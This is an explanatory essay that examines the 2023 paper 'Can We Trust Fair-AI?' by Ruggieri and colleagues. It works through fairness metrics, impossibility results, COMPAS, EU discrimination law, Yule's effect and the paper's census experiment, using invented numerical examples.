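# "Can We Trust Fair-AI?": the critique of fairness research by Salvatore Ruggieri and colleagues

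## What is fair-AI, and what does the paper ask of it?

*Can We Trust Fair-AI?* (2023), by Ruggieri, Alvarez and colleagues, is a short critical survey of the methods that computer scientists use to keep automated decisions from treating people unfairly. Its five authors call these methods and the research behind them fair-AI. They ask how far people can trust fair-AI and how much it does for society. They argue that the methods rest on simplifications that can make them useless, or even harmful to the groups they should protect. They want to complement fair-AI with wider practices of design, development and verification rather than abandon it.

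Banks, universities and employers often use software to score applicants. The software is usually a statistical model that learns the patterns in past cases, including unfair ones. Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, give the example of university admissions. If administrators consistently undervalued women, a system that learns from their decisions is likely to undervalue women too. Fair-AI methods are meant to detect, reduce or monitor such biases. The most important of these is discrimination against legally protected groups.

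### What the methods do

Hiring is a convenient example because the software is already common there. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2023) cites a count of more than 250 AI tools for personnel departments and an average of more than 100 candidates per job posting. Suppose a company has ten years of applications for sales jobs, each with the recruiters' decision. It trains a model on these records, the model gives every new applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the company shortlists everyone who scores above 0.5.

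Detection, which researchers also call discrimination discovery or fairness testing, begins with an analyst checking whether some groups do worse than others in the recruiters' past decisions or the model's new ones. The analyst might find, for example, that women are shortlisted much less often than men.

The analyst can now change the data, the training or the use of the finished model. Pre-processing changes the data. She might give extra weight to the records of women whom the recruiters accepted, until the weighted records show no association between sex and acceptance. In-processing changes the training, which normally adjusts a model to reduce its prediction errors. She adds a penalty for the gap between women's and men's scores, so that training balances reducing the gap against reducing errors. Post-processing keeps the model but changes how the company uses the scores, for instance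 by shortlisting men above 0.5 and women above 0.45. Ruggieri and colleagues use post-processing in their own experiment, with a separate threshold for each racial group.

Which of these a company chooses depends partly on what it can get at. According to *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023), pre-processing needs the training data but not necessarily the model, in-processing needs the model during training, and most post-processing methods need only the output. A company that rents its model from a vendor may therefore have only the last option. Researchers have preferred to work on the training: of 341 publications that Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, surveyed, 212 intervene there, against 123 that change the data and 56 that correct the output. (A publication can count more than once.)

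The company still has to monitor the system's decisions once it is in use. The next year's applicants may come from other schools or regions, and a measurement made during training may then no longer hold.

### How the metrics work

Each of these steps needs a fairness metric, a number that measures how differently a system treats groups or similar individuals. Ruggieri and colleagues report more than 20 definitions and sort them into group, individual and causal metrics. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) still uses this division.

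Group metrics compare the statistics of decisions across social groups, such as the share of women and the share of men on the shortlist. Individual metrics compare people, on the principle that applicants who are similar in the characteristics that matter for the job should get similar decisions. Someone first has to define "similar", which is hard because it means deciding, for example, how many years of experience a second language is worth. Buyl and De Bie object that an unbiased test of similarity would be enough to build an unbiased classifier, so the definition is as hard to find as the solution. Causal metrics measure how the decision would change if the sensitive feature, here sex, were different. A woman's sex may have affected her education and earlier jobs as well as the recruiter's opinion of her, and a causal metric can separate these effects. But this requires knowledge of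 what influences what, which the records alone do not supply.

Group metrics are the most common in practice. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) covers 95 papers on fairness in software, of which 56 deal with group fairness, 36 with individual fairness and only two with causal fairness. Most of the formulas in *Can We Trust Fair-AI?* are also group metrics, which can be computed from a small table. In the example below, the numbers are invented and the company somehow knows which applicants would do the job well.

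| | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Suitable for the job | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Suitable and shortlisted | 48 | 24 | 72 |
| Unsuitable for the job | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Unsuitable and shortlisted | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Shortlisted in all | 56 | 30 | 86 |

R denotes the sensitive feature, with R = 1 for women and R = 0 for men. Ŷ is the decision, with Ŷ = 1 for a place on the shortlist. Y is the ground truth, the correct answer used to judge the decision, with Y = 1 for a suitable applicant.

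Independence, written Ŷ ⊥⊥ R, means that the decision is statistically unrelated to the sensitive feature, so that both groups reach the shortlist at the same rate. Here they do not: 56% of men get there and 30% of women. The risk difference measures the size of the failure by subtracting one rate from the other:

P(Ŷ = 1 | R = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | R = 0) = 0.30 − 0.56 = −0.26

Women are 26 percentage points behind. The risk difference takes no account of who is suitable.

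Separation, written Ŷ ⊥⊥ R | Y, requires the decision to be unrelated to the sensitive feature among people with the same ground truth. Suitable women should therefore be shortlisted at the same rate as suitable men, and unsuitable women at the same rate as unsuitable men. The decisions in the table meet neither condition. The company shortlists 80% of the suitable men (48 of 60) but 60% of the suitable women (24 of 40). Among the unsuitable, it shortlists 20% of the men and 10% of the women, so men also benefit more from its mistakes.

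The equality of opportunity gap, or EOP, covers only the suitable applicants. Ruggieri and colleagues define it for each group as the share of truly positive cases that the system finds in the whole population, minus the share it finds in that group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, R = i)

The company finds 72 of the 100 suitable applicants, so the EOP is 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12 for women and 0.72 − 0.80 = −0.08 for men. A positive EOP means that the system overlooks the group's suitable candidates more often than average, and a negative EOP means that it overlooks them less often. The men's figure is nearer to zero because more of the suitable applicants are men, which pulls the overall average towards their rate. Fabris and colleagues describe a variant that compares the two groups directly, which would give 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20. No version of the EOP measures how the system treats unsuitable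 applicants, so a system can have an EOP of zero for every group and still violate separation.

Suppose the company repairs its system so that it shortlists 32 of the 40 suitable women and 12 of the 60 unsuitable ones. It then shortlists 80% of the suitable and 20% of the unsuitable candidates of each sex, so separation holds and the EOP is zero for both women and men. But the shortlist has 44 women and 56 men, a risk difference of −0.12, because the table contains fewer suitable women than men. The repaired system is therefore fair by separation and EOP but not by risk difference.

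It also depends on what the company can know. Fabris and colleagues imagine a company that rejects every metric based on the ground truth, because it sees signs of a candidate's fitness only long after the hiring decision.

### Who wrote the paper, and what kind of paper it is

Two of the paper's five authors helped to start the field that they criticise. In *Discrimination aware data mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) studied rules that a program extracts from a database, such as those a bank might use to approve credit. They found that deleting the sensitive features does not always prevent discrimination, because an innocent-looking rule can discriminate when combined with background knowledge. The classic case is redlining, in which a lender refuses applicants from a certain neighbourhood and so, in effect, excludes the minority who live there.

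Ruggieri and colleagues date the field from this work and from a 2009 paper by Kamiran and Calders. Alvarez, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues call both works pioneering in *Policy advice and best practices on bias and fairness in AI* (2024), but Ruggieri co-wrote that paper too. The mathematics of fairness is older. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, researchers looked for ways to measure unfairness in educational and employment tests, and by the mid-1970s they had several statistical definitions and knew that these conflicted. Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues recount in *Fair Enough?* (2023) that this research had mostly disappeared by the end of the decade, probably in part for lack of agreement on what counts as unfair. The study of discrimination in patterns that machines learn from data began only in 2008.

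The other authors also work in the field. Ruggieri is a professor of computer science at Pisa, and the University of Pisa's page *Salvatore Ruggieri* lists him as programme co-chair of the 2020 ACM conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Jose Alvarez, Andrea Pugnana and Laura State worked at Pisa or at the nearby Scuola Normale Superiore, Alvarez as a doctoral student under Ruggieri. The European Union funded the work through NoBIAS, a research and training project that ran from January 2020 to June 2024. It trained 15 doctoral students from computer science, law and the social sciences to address bias in data, algorithms and results, according to CORDIS's *Fairness awareness training helps researchers reduce AI bias*.

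The paper appeared at the February 2023 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). AAAI (2023) listed it as a summary paper in a track for established researchers. For that track, AAAI asked for a "personal synthetic view" of a topic in two to six pages, excluding references. The paper has six pages of text and four of references.

"Can We Trust Fair-AI?" names five faults in fairness research. "Hyper-focus on abstract metrics" means choosing one number and optimising it. "The impossibility of fairness" means that in most cases nobody can collect the ground truth properly. (The better-known theorems showing that some metrics are incompatible come under hyper-focus instead.) "Lack of source criticism" is neglect of where data and their categories come from. "Insufficient robust modeling" is reliance on correlations or on doubtful causal assumptions,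 and "lack of compositionality" means that combining fair parts does not guarantee a fair whole. The paper also describes a statistical trap, Yule's effect, and includes an experiment on US census data in which a correction that narrows racial gaps nationally widens some of them within states. Its proposed remedies include letting a model pass certain cases to a human.

Much of this was not new. Ruggieri and colleagues credit earlier critics with the main complaint, that researchers reduce fairness to the optimisation of a metric, and they rely mostly on other people's surveys and results. They also did not measure how common the faults are. They write that research without causal methods typically tests for independence alone, or separation alone, and then corrects the system "blindly", with few exceptions. They give no count of papers to support this, so the claim rests on their judgement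 as people who know the literature well.

The paper contains neither a legal analysis nor an accusation of "fairness-washing", though readers who come to it from the public debate may expect both. Ruggieri and colleagues mention legally protected groups and list legal constraints among the things to consider in choosing a metric, but they examine no statute or court case and refer to other authors for the legal basis of the metrics. They never use the term "fairness-washing", but they do warn of a "false claim of fairness", which can arise without anyone intending it. If a practitioner treats a company's past hiring decisions as the ground truth, the model will pick up any bias in those decisions and still look fair when compared with them. Regoli and colleagues take the term "fairwashing" from work on explaining opaque models, where it means selectively using convenient methods to create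 an impression of ethical conduct.

Two other critiques from the same period reach related conclusions. Buyl and De Bie describe eight limitations that AI research cannot remove by itself, and conclude that fair-AI can still be a valuable part of broader solutions, though it is no panacea. Regoli and colleagues, most of them at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, argue that demanding fair algorithms is nearly meaningless until society settles ten open questions, such as which groups to protect and what can justify a disparity between them.

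## Why does a good fairness score not show that a system is fair or lawful?

The repaired hiring system in the earlier example met separation but still shortlisted fewer women than men. Closing that gap would have meant giving up either separation or any ability to tell suitable applicants from unsuitable ones. This conflict between metrics is the starting point for the first fault that Ruggieri and colleagues describe, "hyper-focus on abstract metrics". A designer who cannot satisfy every metric has to choose one, and the score she reports depends on her choice.

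### Choosing a metric

Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in group A are qualified, and 20 of 100 in group B. A perfect classifier accepts exactly those 70 people. It makes no mistakes in either group, so it satisfies separation. But it accepts 50% of group A and 20% of group B, so it fails independence by 30 percentage points. To accept 35% of each group, it would have to reject 15 qualified people in A and accept 15 unqualified people in B. Separation would then fail, because it would accept every qualified applicant in B but only 70% of those in A.

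Imperfect systems have the same problem. Let t be the share of qualified people that a system accepts and f the share of unqualified people that it accepts. Separation means that t and f are the same in both groups. If the shares of qualified people are p in group A and q in group B, the gap in acceptance rates is

(t − f) × (p − q)

This is zero only if the groups have equal shares of qualified people, or if t equals f, in which case the system is no better than a lottery.

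Ruggieri and colleagues cite two theorems from 2017 for this clash, one by Chouldechova and one by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan. Strictly, those theorems concern a different pair of demands, as Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Possibility of Fairness*. The theorems show that a system cannot have both equal error rates and equally reliable predictions in two groups unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate (the share of people for whom the predicted outcome is true).

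This second clash is the one behind the dispute over COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica analysed it, and it turned out to have unequal false positive rates: people who did not reoffend were more likely to get a high-risk label in one racial group than in another. Yet COMPAS was equally calibrated, which means that a given score went with about the same rate of reoffending in each group. Both findings can be true at once. Chouldechova's equation shows why, for a system that gives a yes-or-no label:

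false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the base rate and precision is the share of high-risk labels that prove correct. In an invented example, precision is 60% in both groups and the system misses 40% of those who reoffend in each. If half of the first group and a fifth of the second reoffend, the false positive rates are 40% and 10% respectively. A member of the first group who does not reoffend is four times as likely to be labelled high-risk as one in the second, although the label is equally reliable for both groups. Alvarez and colleagues suggest that the designers of COMPAS and the journalists may simply have looked at the matter from different perspectives.

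Even a designer who has settled on independence must still decide how to measure a departure from it. She can use the risk difference or divide one group's rate by the other's. The two can rank the same cases differently, as with these two invented lenders:

| | Refused, group 1 | Refused, group 2 | Difference | Ratio of refusals | Ratio of acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lender | 50% | 40% | 10 points | 1.25 | 0.83 |
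| Second lender | 6% | 2% | 4 points | 3.00 | 0.96 |

The first lender looks worse by difference, and the second looks much worse by the ratio of refusals. But the second lender looks nearly perfect by the ratio of acceptances. Ruggieri and colleagues report that the subgroups with the largest differences in a dataset are not the ones with the largest ratios. An auditor who investigates only the worst cases will therefore investigate different people depending on which measure they use.

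Bell and colleagues reply that practitioners rarely need exact equality. They let the false positive rate, false negative rate and precision differ slightly between groups, and count the combinations of these values that are still possible. With a tolerance of five percentage points, many are possible if the groups' base rates differ by less than 20 points, and they say differences of 10 to 15 points are common. They also tested, on 16 prediction tasks from five real datasets, whether one could select a given share of people within the tolerances without losing precision. For employment in New York, this was possible for both sex and race, whatever share one selected. For a school-leavers' test in German in Ukraine, where the base rate was 27% among rural pupils and 9% among urban ones, it was not possible for any share.

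This is good evidence that the theorems are less restrictive than they seem, but it has limits. The search used the true outcomes to pick people, so it shows that a suitable selection exists. Building a model that finds one in advance is harder. The search also did not cover independence, where tolerance helps less. In the example with 50 and 20 qualified applicants, a system that accepts 80% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified has an 18-point gap in acceptance rates. Allowing both rates to be five points higher in group B reduces the gap only to 13 points.

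Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, adjust a finished model's output to bring it as close as possible to satisfying independence, separation and equal precision together. In their experiments, fairness improved across the different definitions with little loss of performance, but the three cannot all hold exactly except in special cases.

Plečko and Bareinboim give a different answer in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*. They split the gap between the groups' predictions into parts that arise through different causal routes. Someone then decides whether each route counts as a business necessity, a legal term for a difference that the decision-maker may legitimately use. If a route counts, its effect on the prediction should equal its effect on the real outcome; otherwise, it should have no effect on the prediction. Allowing no routes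 gives independence, while allowing all of them gives predictive parity, which requires predictions to be equally reliable in each group.

Plečko and Bareinboim try this method on COMPAS. In the predictions, the gap between non-white and white defendants consists of about 6 points that come directly from race, 7.7 that come through criminal record and the current charge, and 3.8 that are associated with age and sex. In actual reoffending, the figures are about 0, 5.1 and 3.2. If a court allowed only the differences associated with age and sex, the COMPAS predictions would fail. But Plečko and Bareinboim chose that rule arbitrarily, for illustration, and a court that also allowed criminal record would apply a different test to the same figures. Their results still show a trade-off between the two metrics as the rule changes. The method makes the choice of which differences to allow clearer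 and easier for lawyers to discuss, but somebody still has to make it. The method also needs a causal model that people accept, and it does not deal with separation.

### What a court would ask

*Can We Trust Fair-AI?* notes in a footnote that people sometimes wrongly call the ratio of two groups' selection rates "disparate impact", though it offers no legal analysis. Disparate impact is a doctrine in US law about practices that look neutral but harm a protected group. An employer can defend such a practice as necessary to the business, and the ratio does not measure whether it is necessary. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) still lists disparate impact as a ratio that should be at least 0.8.

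Three of the five authors also worked on a 2024 policy paper by Alvarez and colleagues, which explains why discrimination by AI is hard to prove in the European Union. Victims may not know that a system has disadvantaged them, and may be unable to get the information that would show it. The law has traditionally focused on a causal link between a person's protected characteristic and their treatment, but most models provide only correlations. A model can also disadvantage people through a proxy for a characteristic it never uses, as in redlining. EU law protects a closed list of characteristics, and at the time the EU's Court of Justice had not explicitly recognised discrimination against people at the intersection of two groups, such as Black women. Testing for bias is also legally difficult because it often requires sensitive personal data, which EU privacy law restricts.

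In the doctoral thesis *Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, Álvarez, the paper's second author, sets out the elements of a discrimination case, taking them from legal work by Weerts and colleagues. A claimant must connect the decision with a protected characteristic and show evidence of less favourable treatment or a particular disadvantage. If the evidence is sufficient, the defendant must disprove discrimination. In principle, the defendant cannot offer an objective justification for direct discrimination, where the decision rests on the characteristic itself. Indirect discrimination, where a neutral criterion puts a group at a disadvantage, can be objectively justified, and therefore lawful, if the criterion serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate, which courts decide case by case.

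A fairness metric can help show that a group is disadvantaged, but it cannot establish whether the disadvantage is justified. Suppose that a delivery company shortlists 56% of men and 30% of women because it requires a lorry licence. The company has a much stronger defence if the job involves driving lorries than if it involves answering the telephone, although the gap is the same in both cases. Conversely, a company with equal shortlisting rates still discriminates directly if it rejects one woman because she is a woman, even if it favours another woman elsewhere.

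Lawyers also disagree about what counts as direct discrimination when a model makes the decision. According to Álvarez, the dominant view is that it depends on whether the model receives the protected characteristic as an input. Critics object that a model can infer sex or race from other data and use it anyway. The distinction matters because a company can try to justify its criterion only if the discrimination is indirect. Some lawyers also hold that EU law aims to correct past injustice as well as ensure equal treatment today. Álvarez gives the example of a company that hires equal numbers of men and women, but a year later most of the recruits who remain are men. A fairness score computed at hiring would not reflect that later imbalance.

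The EU AI Act's rules on biased data cover high-risk systems and do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timetable updated in October 2026, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, and most of the supporting technical standards are unfinished. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, describes the European Commission's method for EU-funded researchers to assess risks to rights. The method grades likelihood and severity on four levels and uses no numeric scores.

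### Missing and misleading data

Separation and the equality of opportunity gap both require the ground truth, which is often unavailable. For example, a bank learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Suppose a bank lends to 60 of 100 applicants in each of two groups, and 54 of the 60 repay in each. Its records for the two groups look identical. But suppose also that 10 of the 40 refused applicants in the first group would have repaid, compared with 30 of the 40 in the second. The bank has then accepted 84% of creditworthy applicants in the first group (54 of 64) and 64% in the second (54 of 84), a 20-point gap that its records don't show.

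Ruggieri and colleagues overstate their own argument when they call this fault "the impossibility of fairness". They write that collecting the ground truth is in most cases impossible, expensive or unethical, but some of these obstacles are easier to overcome than others. A bank could lend to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse and accept the losses as the cost of the information, but a court could hardly release defendants at random for the same purpose. Lenders also use statistical methods, known as reject inference, to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved, and researchers have tried a similar idea for fairness metrics. These estimates depend on assumptions about people whose behaviour nobody observed, so a score that relies on them should be reported with those assumptions.

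Even when labels exist, they may not record what the analyst wants to know. The analysis of COMPAS used reoffending within two years as its ground truth, but Alvarez and colleagues point out that the data record re-arrests. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents are more likely to be caught for the same offence, and the data will make them look more dangerous. People who label examples for online hate speech datasets tend to mark African American English as offensive. Researchers usually combine several labellers' answers by majority vote, which hides any disagreement. An alternative, perspectivism, keeps the separate answers and designs methods that use them.

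Alvarez and colleagues go further and call ground truth a myth that "does not exist in a structurally unjust and unequal society". This conflates what happened with what should be done. Whether a borrower repaid a loan is a fact even in an unjust society, but perfect records would not settle whether a bank should refuse someone whose low income results from discrimination, because that depends on lenders' obligations to people.

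The categories in the data need the same scrutiny as the labels. Ruggieri and colleagues want fairness researchers to take up source criticism, the historian's practice of asking who made a document, for what purpose, and what is missing from it. If a dataset records gender only as male or female, no metric computed from it can show how a system treats non-binary people. The way people are grouped also affects the result. Suppose a company accepts 40% of white men, 60% of white women, 60% of Black men and 40% of Black women, and the four groups are equally large. Its acceptance rate is 50% for each sex and 50% for each race, yet Black women are accepted less often than white women. The obvious remedy is to check the smaller groups, but this usually leaves fewer ways to satisfy several metrics at once, because, as Bell and colleagues prove, base rates differ at least as much between such combined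 groups as between the broad ones.

Many datasets that fairness researchers use come with little information about why and how they were created. Alvarez and colleagues mention proposals for better documentation and for a profession of dataset archivists. These would help an analyst decide how far to trust a score, but even good documentation does not supply data about the people a dataset leaves out.

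### Fair parts, unfair whole

A decision usually passes through several steps. Ruggieri and colleagues cite studies in which filling in missing values, choosing which features the model may use and adjusting its settings each affected fairness. They also cite Dwork and Ilvento's 2019 result that combining parts that are fair separately can produce an unfair whole.

Parts that each satisfy a fairness metric can form a system that doesn't, because the final result depends on how their decisions overlap. Suppose an employer uses a CV filter and an online test, and hires those who pass both. Each alone would pass 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, so each satisfies independence. Among the men, the same 50 people pass both, but only 25 women do. This could happen if the filter favours long experience and the test favours recent training, and the men who have one also have the other, while half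 the women have only one. The employer then hires 50 men and 25 women. If applicants needed to pass only one of the two, the employer would instead hire 50 men and 75 women.

When the steps come in sequence, an employer can test them one at a time without being misled by measuring the second step only on the people who passed the first. Here that shows the problem, because the test passes all 50 of the remaining men but only 25 of the 50 remaining women. If men and women pass the first step at equal rates, and those who passed it also pass the second at equal rates, their final rates must be equal, because each final rate is the product of the two. Since parts that seem fair separately can combine into an unfair system, each part should be tested where it will be used. Tests of parts remain useful for finding where a gap arises.

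This becomes harder when one of the parts is a person. A recruiter may overrule the software more often for some applicants than for others, and the vendor's tests will not include the recruiter. Ruggieri and colleagues therefore want the analysis to cover the software, people and procedures together. An employer can do that more easily than a vendor, who may never see whom its customers hire.

### False assurance

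Faults in the data can make a biased system look better than an unbiased one. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women are suitable for a job. Past recruiters accepted all 50 suitable men but only 25 of the suitable women, and nobody else. A company treats those decisions as the ground truth and trains a model that reproduces them exactly. Against the recruiters' decisions, the model has perfect accuracy, satisfies separation and has an equality of opportunity gap of zero for both sexes. But it selects every suitable man and only half of the suitable women, so the gap measured against real suitability is 0.25 for women and −0.25 for men. A model that selected all the suitable women would score worse on the company's test, because 25 of them would count as errors.

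Independence does not use the ground truth and would have flagged this model, which accepts 50% of men and 25% of women. But the company could answer that fewer women were suitable, and its records would appear to support that claim.

The company in the example believes its score, so its false claim of fairness is an honest error. Fairwashing means making such a claim deliberately, and the second lender in the table above could do it without falsifying any figures. It refuses one group three times as often as the other, but it could publish only the ratio of acceptance rates, 0.96, which is above the threshold of 0.8 given by Bian and You. Alvarez and colleagues describe the incentive, which is that a company required to explain its system wants to meet the obligation without harming its own interests, while the people affected want enough detail to enforce their rights.

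An outsider who sees only the published score cannot tell the honest company from the dishonest lender. An auditor has to ask where the honest company's labels came from to find its mistake. She also needs the underlying counts, and the freedom to choose the metric herself, to catch the lender.

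## Can a correction that is fair on average make things worse?

Ruggieri and colleagues argue that when designers try to close a gap between two groups, as they usually do, they can hurt the people they want to help. Part of the gap may come from the sensitive feature and part from another factor correlated with it, and the overall gap does not show how much comes from each. They call neglecting this distinction "insufficient robust modeling", and it leads to their main statistical argument, Yule's effect.

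### When to close a gap

Suppose a lender operates in two states and accepts applicants from one racial group at a higher rate than applicants from the other. State of residence could be a confounder, a variable that produces an association between the sensitive feature and the decision without being an effect of the sensitive feature. If one group lives mostly in the state where the lender accepts a larger share of applicants, that group will have a higher acceptance rate even if the lender ignores race. Education could be a mediator, a variable through which the sensitive feature affects the decision. This happens if people get worse schooling because of their race and the lender considers schooling.

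The risk difference includes the effects of both. The average causal effect, or ACE, leaves out the confounder's contribution. It is the average change in the decision if the sensitive feature were set to one value instead of the other:

P(Ŷ = 1 | do(R = 1)) − P(Ŷ = 1 | do(R = 0))

The word "do" marks an imagined intervention that gives everyone the same value of R, as opposed to a comparison of people who already differ in R. If Z is the only confounder, an analyst can calculate the ACE from ordinary records with the adjustment formula:

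ACE = Σ_z [P(Ŷ = 1 | R = 1, Z = z) − P(Ŷ = 1 | R = 0, Z = z)] × P(Z = z)

She multiplies the gap within each state by that state's share of the whole population and adds up the results. Windows on Theory's *Causality and Fairness* (2021) contrasts this with an ordinary conditional probability, which weights each state by its share of one group. If two groups are spread differently across the states, the risk difference therefore uses different weights for each group, while the ACE uses the same weights for both.

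Ruggieri and colleagues derive a rule from this for a decision that depends only on R and one other variable. If the other variable is a mediator, the ACE equals the risk difference, so any gap is unfair and the designer should correct it. If the other variable is a confounder, she should calculate the ACE and correct the system only if the result is not zero.

The rule works for the risk difference, but the odds ratio can differ between the states and the country even without confounding. Suppose half of each group lives in each state. One state accepts 90% of group 1 and 50% of group 0, and the other accepts 50% of group 1 and 10% of group 0. The odds ratio is 9 in both states but only about 5.4 in the country as a whole.

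### Simpson's paradox and Yule's effect

In an invented population of 1,000 people, group 1 has 400 members in state A and 100 in state B. Group 0 has 100 in A and 400 in B. The table gives acceptance rates under three sets of decisions.

| | Group 1 in A | Group 0 in A | Group 1 in B | Group 0 in B | Risk difference | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rates for both groups in each state | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 24 points | 0 |
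| After closing the national gap | 48% | 72% | 8% | 32% | 0 | −24 points |
| A separate case with no national gap | 50% | 90% | 50% | 40% | 0 | −15 points |

The top row shows Simpson's paradox in the narrow sense that Ruggieri and colleagues use, in which an overall association vanishes within every subpopulation. The lender accepts 260 of the 500 people in group 1 (52%) and 140 of the 500 in group 0 (28%). But within each state it accepts both groups at the same rate, so under the rule the designer should leave the system unchanged.

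Suppose she looks only at the national figures. She lowers group 1's acceptance rate by 12 points in both states and raises group 0's by 12. The lender now accepts 200 people from each group, which closes the national gap. But in each state, group 1's acceptance rate is now 24 points below group 0's, when the two were equal before.

The corrected system is an example of Yule's effect, in which two variables are unassociated overall but associated within subpopulations. The statistician G. Udny Yule described it in 1903. The bottom row is another example, which could arise without any correction. Half of the population lives in each state, so the ACE is 0.5 × (50 − 90) + 0.5 × (50 − 40) = −15 points. An auditor who tested only for independence would find nothing wrong.

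Ruggieri and colleagues write that the "blind" corrections they criticise typically come "after observing" that the decision and the sensitive feature are independent. Álvarez repeats this in his thesis. They must mean dependent, because an independent decision would need no correction and their argument starts from a large risk difference.

### The census experiment

Ruggieri and colleagues use ACSIncome, a dataset drawn from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, to illustrate the problem. Ding, Hardt and colleagues created it in *Retiring Adult* (2021) to replace an older income dataset that more than 300 fairness papers had used. The task is to predict whether a working person earns more than $50,000 a year. The 2018 data contain about 1.66 million records from the 50 states and Puerto Rico.

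Ruggieri and colleagues trained a classifier on 67% of the data and tested it on the other 33%. They used LightGBM, a standard method that combines many small decision trees. They then gave each racial group its own threshold, chosen to bring the groups' equality of opportunity gaps (EOPs) close to zero nationally. (A positive EOP is a disadvantage for the group's high earners.)

The correction worked nationally, but the results within states varied. "Other races" in Idaho went from overlooked to strongly favoured. In Puerto Rico, the same category went from an EOP near zero to a large advantage. Asians in Connecticut went from favoured to disfavoured, and the EOP of Asians in Alaska rose. Accuracy fell by up to 10% in some places, with no clear geographical pattern.

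A likely explanation is that a national threshold for a racial group shifts its results in the same direction in every state. If the classifier overlooks high earners of "other races" in most states, it will find more of them with a lower threshold, including in states where they had no disadvantage. A higher threshold for Asians would have the opposite effect. All the changes above fit this explanation.

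Correcting each state separately would avoid the problem but require 51 sets of thresholds, some based on very few people. Ruggieri and colleagues instead grouped the states into five clusters with similar racial compositions and corrected each cluster. The mean absolute EOP, which ignores whether a gap is positive or negative, was 0.258 without correction, 0.119 after the national correction and 0.105 after the clustered one. Álvarez adds that clustering loses detail, which may make it unattractive for some tasks. States with similar racial compositions can also have very different labour markets.

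### How strong is the evidence?

The national correction more than halved the average gap, so the experiment does not show that it made things worse overall. The harm is local, and its size is uncertain because Ruggieri and colleagues report neither group sizes nor confidence intervals. Nine racial categories in 51 places make 459 possible groups, and the EOP counts only the high earners in each. If a group has 20 high earners in the test data and the classifier normally finds 70% of them, chance alone could move the group's result by 20 percentage points in either direction. The groups of Asians in Alaska and "other races" in Idaho may well be about this small.

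The comparison uses the same people before and after the correction, so the correction did change decisions about them. But in a group of 20, four changed decisions would move the EOP by about 20 points, and the result might have been different with another 20 people.

A related problem is that sampling noise inflates the average. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prove that this happens with measures such as the mean absolute deviation between groups, because errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. If every group had 20 high earners and no real gap, the mean absolute EOP would still be about 0.08, so some of the 0.119 and the 0.105 may be noise. The small advantage of clustering is especially doubtful. On the older income dataset, Lum and colleagues found statistically significant gaps between groups with ordinary measures, but not after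 correcting for this inflation.

Results for small groups also depend on which people are in the test data. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) randomly split two standard datasets 20 times into two thirds for training and one third for testing. For one small group in the COMPAS data, the gap in favourable predictions would have exceeded a fixed limit of 10 points, and so been flagged as unfair, in roughly half of the splits. Ruggieri and colleagues describe only one split. They published their code, so others could repeat the experiment with more splits and add the missing counts.

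Ding and colleagues had already published better evidence for the general point that fairness varies from place to place. They found that the same correction could reduce the gap between white and Black people's rates of positive predictions by about 10 points in some states and by almost nothing in others. A model corrected in one state often failed the same test in another. They also compared national and state-by-state correction, with confidence intervals. Adjusting thresholds nationally reduced the gap from 17.7 points to 0.3, and adjusting them by state brought it to −0.6. Accuracy was 79.2% with national correction and 80.2% with state correction. The uncorrected state models were already about a point more accurate than the national model, so training separate models probably explains most of that advantage.

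Those results concern independence, as does the argument about Simpson's paradox and the ACE. The experiment by Ruggieri and colleagues uses the EOP, which is a measure of separation. They connect the two by noting that separation in the whole population neither implies nor follows from separation within each state. That is correct, but it gives no rule for deciding when to correct an EOP, and they do not calculate an ACE for the income data. The experiment therefore shows that averages can hide local differences, but it does not test the causal rule.

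### Problems with the rule

The ACE is itself an average, so it can hide opposite effects just as the risk difference can. In the bottom row of the table, group 1 is 40 points behind in state A and 10 points ahead in state B. If the designer raises group 1's acceptance rate by 15 points in both states, group 1 ends up 25 points behind in A and 25 ahead in B, and the ACE is zero. Under the rule she has finished, although the gap in B has more than doubled. Ruggieri and colleagues recognise that gaps with opposite signs can add up to zero, but they still base the decision on the sum, which is hard to reconcile with their own warning about averages. A designer who cares about each state would look at the separate terms of the adjustment formula as well as the total.

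Ruggieri and colleagues also treat mediators too simply. They give education and experience as examples and even call them "legitimate business requirements", yet they conclude that any gap passing through a mediator is unfair. *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning* (Rahmattalabi and Xiang, 2022) points out that an employer who ignores race may lawfully hire on education that the job requires, even if earlier discrimination in schools caused the difference in education. An employer who tries to compensate for that discrimination could be sued for reverse discrimination.

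Álvarez takes a more flexible view elsewhere in his thesis. He describes work by Kilbertus and colleagues in which people decide which effects of the sensitive feature to accept as non-discriminatory. Plečko and Bareinboim's division of a gap into separate causal routes, described earlier, requires a similar decision. On this view, a nonzero ACE is a reason to investigate a system, but whether to correct the system depends on which routes the effect takes.

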